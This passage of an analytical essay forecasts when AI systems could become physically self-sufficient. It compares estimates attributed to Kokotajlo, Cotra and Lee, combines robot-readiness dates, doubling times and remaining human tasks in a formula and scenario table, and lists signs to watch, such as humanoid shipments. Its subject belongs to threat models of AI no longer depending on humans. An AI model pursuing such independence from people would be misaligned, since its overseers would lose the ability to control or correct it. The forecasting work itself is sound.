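Kokotajlo's estimate is much faster. Replying to Todd's calculation about car factories, he guessed that the world would make a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, assuming that superintelligent AIs directed all the work and governments waived the red tape. Without such AI, he guessed that a wartime effort could raise production from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years, which would require tenfold growth every year. By his own rough account, combat aircraft production in the Second World War grew tenfold only in the first year or two and then about doubled each year.

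The one-year figure seems too fast for anything like today's robots. Even if companies were already making a million humanoids a year, output would have to double about every five weeks, and a new factory takes months to build. Superintelligent managers could convert existing factories and simplify the designs, but they would also have to expand every layer of suppliers at the same speed. Kokotajlo called the figure a rough guess and found it easier to imagine the process going faster than slower.

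### Three timelines

Simple arithmetic can combine these stages into a date:

date = R + D × log₂(N/1,000,000) + L.

R is the year in which robots can do nearly all the physical work, and N is the number of robots the AI's industry needs. D is the robot population's doubling time in years, after subtracting breakdowns. L is the number of further years needed to remove the last human tasks. The formula starts with a million capable robots, roughly the number of humanoids that IDC forecasts companies will have shipped by the end of 2030.

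| Input | Fast | Middle | Slow | Middle date if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the thinking | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 | 2043 in both cases |
| Robots can do the work (R) | 2029 | 2033 | 2045 | 2039 to 2055 |
| Robots needed (N) | 10 million | 30 million | 300 million | 2041 to 2046 |
| Doubling time (D) | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years | 2040 to 2048 |
| Removing the last tasks (L) | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years | 2039 to 2053 |
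| **Self-sufficient AI** | **2031** | **2043** | **2076** | |

The fast case assumes that existing robot bodies need only better software and that superintelligent AI manages production. Ten million working robots by early 2030 would be well ahead of what Denain and Rivière think ordinary engineers could achieve. Removing the last tasks that still need humans in a year would also require taking over existing chip factories, since a new one takes three to five years to build.

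The middle case takes its date for capable robots from the Metaculus estimates, rounded up. Its doubling time is about what Binder found for a fully automated economy, and it allows five years for chip factories and small suppliers to automate their remaining jobs. Ordinary engineers could do most of the work involved.

The slow case takes its inputs from Lee's argument. The number of robots grows from 1 million to 300 million in about 16 years, within his range of 10 to 20, and the last tasks take another 15. The case ends close to his median because of those inputs, so the match is not evidence that he is right. The fast case likewise takes its inputs from Cotra's argument, so its match with Cotra's five years is not evidence for that estimate.

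The date when robots can do the work has the largest effect, moving the result by 16 years, followed by the time needed to remove the last tasks, which moves it by 14. These two inputs have the least evidence, so their ranges are wide. The number of robots the AI needs matters little, because if it needed ten times as many, the population would have to double only 3.3 more times.

The date when AI can do the thinking has no direct effect on the middle case, because AI would be ready years before there were enough robots. But that date matters a great deal if better AI also speeds up robotics. Suppose AI reached this point in 2028, got robots working by 2029 and cut their doubling time to four months. The middle date would then move from 2043 to 2036, even allowing five years for the last tasks. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is therefore about how far intelligence can speed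 up physical engineering.

Physical independence might never arrive, though a long delay seems more likely than a permanent barrier. Robots might wear out faster than they could build replacements, or some essential task might always need a person. Lee suggests that the human hand could keep an advantage because it consists of living cells that repair themselves. He compares it to a bird, which can land on a branch using very little energy. Engineers still cannot build a machine that does this. But aircraft became useful without landing on branches, and an AI could likewise redesign its machines so that they could be maintained without human hands.

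### Signs to watch

Cotra and Lee mostly agreed about what would change their minds over the next two or three years. Both would watch how good robot hands are, what robots cost and how many humanoids companies make, and Lee stressed that ease of repair matters too. Cotra would also track automation throughout the AI supply chain, including chip plants and power generation. Lee thinks that measure could mislead, because he expects specialised machines to leave people with an essential part of the work. For him, the warning sign would be humanoids replacing a growing share of workers.

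Cotra asks whether $100 million would be enough to build one excellent robot hand. If it would, the remaining problem is cost, which usually falls with experience. Hands have become much cheaper and more dexterous, but their durability seems to be improving more slowly. They last a month or two under steady work.

She also said that a complete lack of progress in general-purpose robot control would push her dates back. There has been some progress. Newsroom America reports that a model from the company Physical Intelligence almost managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. That is still a long way from repairing an unfamiliar machine.

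Price forecasts are moving in Cotra's direction. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters give a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. But a low price helps little if the robot has to go back to the factory every week, as Lee worries. Companies publish very little about repairs.

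Humanoid output is the easiest of these to track. Companies shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to about 54,000, in line with the more than 50,000 that Counterpoint Research (2026) expected in August. The growth from the average quarter in the first half of the year to the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months.

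Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Their number is rising rapidly, but most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places. The number of humanoids doing a full factory job without human intervention would be a better test of his view.

There is no comparable figure for chip plants and power stations, though Cotra's proposed map of the supply chain would provide one. Companies know how many people work at their own sites, but a useful count would also have to include outside technicians who come when something breaks.
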